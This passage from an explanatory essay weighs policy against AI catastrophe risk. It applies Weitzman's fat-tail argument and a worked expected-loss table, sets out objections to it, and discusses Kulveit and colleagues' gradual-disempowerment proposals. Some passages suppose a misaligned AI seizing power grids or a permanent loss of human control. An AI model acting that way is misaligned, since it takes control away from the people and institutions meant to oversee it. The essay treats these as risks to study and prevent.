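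The essay in Resources cites a report that local campaigns had stopped or delayed about $156 billion of planned investment in American data centres, and says that more than a dozen states had considered moratoriums on building them. Opposition already limits what companies can do. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people resist most effectively while others still need their land, votes and labour. If so, their argument predicts early resistance, and the important question is whether people secure lasting protections before their bargaining power declines. Jedlička's objection suggests that a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition will win.

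### Weitzman's argument about rare disasters

Nobody knows how likely a permanent loss of control is. The economist Martin Weitzman, whose work on climate catastrophe the Resources essay applies to AI, argued that this kind of ignorance was a reason to worry more. His argument is about the "tail" of a probability distribution, where the extreme outcomes are.

Human height has a thin tail, which means that the probability falls so fast as height increases that nobody is even twice as tall as average. Wealth has a fat tail, and a few people have millions of times more than most. The difference matters for the expected loss, which is the sum of every possible loss multiplied by its probability. If a loss ten times as large is a hundredth as likely, it adds only a tenth as much to the total. If it is a fifth as likely, it adds twice as much, and a loss ten times larger again adds twice as much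 as that. The total then grows without end unless something limits how bad the loss can be.

Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate damage may have a fat tail because scientists have so little experience of a planet with this much carbon dioxide. When people have to estimate probabilities from few observations, they can't be confident that extreme outcomes are very unlikely. There are even fewer observations of AI systems more capable than people.

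An invented example shows how much a rare outcome can matter.

| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 90% | $1 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| Severe harm | 9.9% | $10 trillion | $0.99 trillion |
| Permanent catastrophe | 0.1% | $10,000 trillion | $10 trillion |

The expected loss is about $11.9 trillion, and 84% of it comes from an outcome that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. A government that planned only for the other two outcomes would prepare for less than a sixth of that loss.

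Other economists objected to the strongest version of the argument, in which the expected loss is infinite. William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that this result depends on special assumptions about how people value extreme losses and how slowly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. Robert Pindyck pointed out in the same year that a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one if the worst possible loss has a limit. He also noted that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, including pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and society can't spend nearly everything it has on each.

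Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Neither approach works for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters give personal guesses, which can differ by a factor of ten or more. The conclusion of the example above depends almost entirely on a probability that no one can measure. Lowering the estimate from 0.1% to 0.001% reduces catastrophe's share of the expected loss from 84% to about 5%.

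Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that, in early 2025, astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor think research might likewise show that the risk from misalignment is zero, and they want governments to fund that research. This is sensible, but astronomers could watch the asteroid from a safe distance for years, whereas the first conclusive evidence about misalignment might be a catastrophe.

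Trying to prevent a catastrophe can also lead to extreme outcomes. A government that controlled all advanced AI in order to stop a takeover would have enormous power over its own citizens, and might keep it. Delay could postpone cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year. A fair calculation has to include these outcomes, and it may then no longer favour restriction. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to take unlikely catastrophes seriously, but it isn't enough to determine which policy would prevent them.

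### Dividing effort between prevention and adaptation

What matters for a budget is how much harm each policy would avert. Suppose one programme would cut the 0.1% chance of catastrophe by a tenth, to 0.09%. In the example, that is worth

0.0001 × $10,000 trillion = $1 trillion.

Suppose a second programme would halve the ordinary and severe harms through better hospitals, software and safety nets. It would be worth about $0.95 trillion, nearly as much as the first. A government should fund both if each costs less than it is worth, and if it can afford only one, it should compare their costs. But if the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, cutting it by a tenth is worth only $10 billion, and adaptation is far better value for money.

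Even a large adaptation budget does little about a true hard limit, just as better fishing rules can't save a reef from a much hotter sea. Anyone who takes permanent loss of control seriously therefore has to put some effort into preventing it, through research on controlling AI, strict limits on what AI systems may do, or one of the proposed pauses. The rest of the budget can go toward the many harms for which adaptation clearly works.

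Some measures help whichever view of AI is right. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that securing power grids against criminals also makes them harder for a misaligned AI to seize, and they favour early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that other measures involve a conflict. Releasing models openly spreads power and helps defenders if AI remains manageable, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would cautiously go ahead with open release for now and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a government that changes its mind can only stop later releases.

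To prevent a gradual loss of human influence, governments would have to protect people's ability to take decisions back from AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI may own and decide, taxes on AI revenue to support human work in important fields, and faster ways for citizens to take part in politics. They expect the limits to be mostly "stopgaps", because companies and countries that ignore them will gain an advantage. A benefits office could also keep enough trained staff to run without AI for a week, and practise doing so once a year.

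They also propose measuring the change, for example by tracking the share of national income that goes to AI and the share of big corporate decisions that AI makes. A legislature could use these figures as triggers, as London's planners use water levels. It would have to set the triggers low, because it needs to pass the law while governments and companies still depend on voters' work and taxes. That may be years before most voters see any reason for the law.
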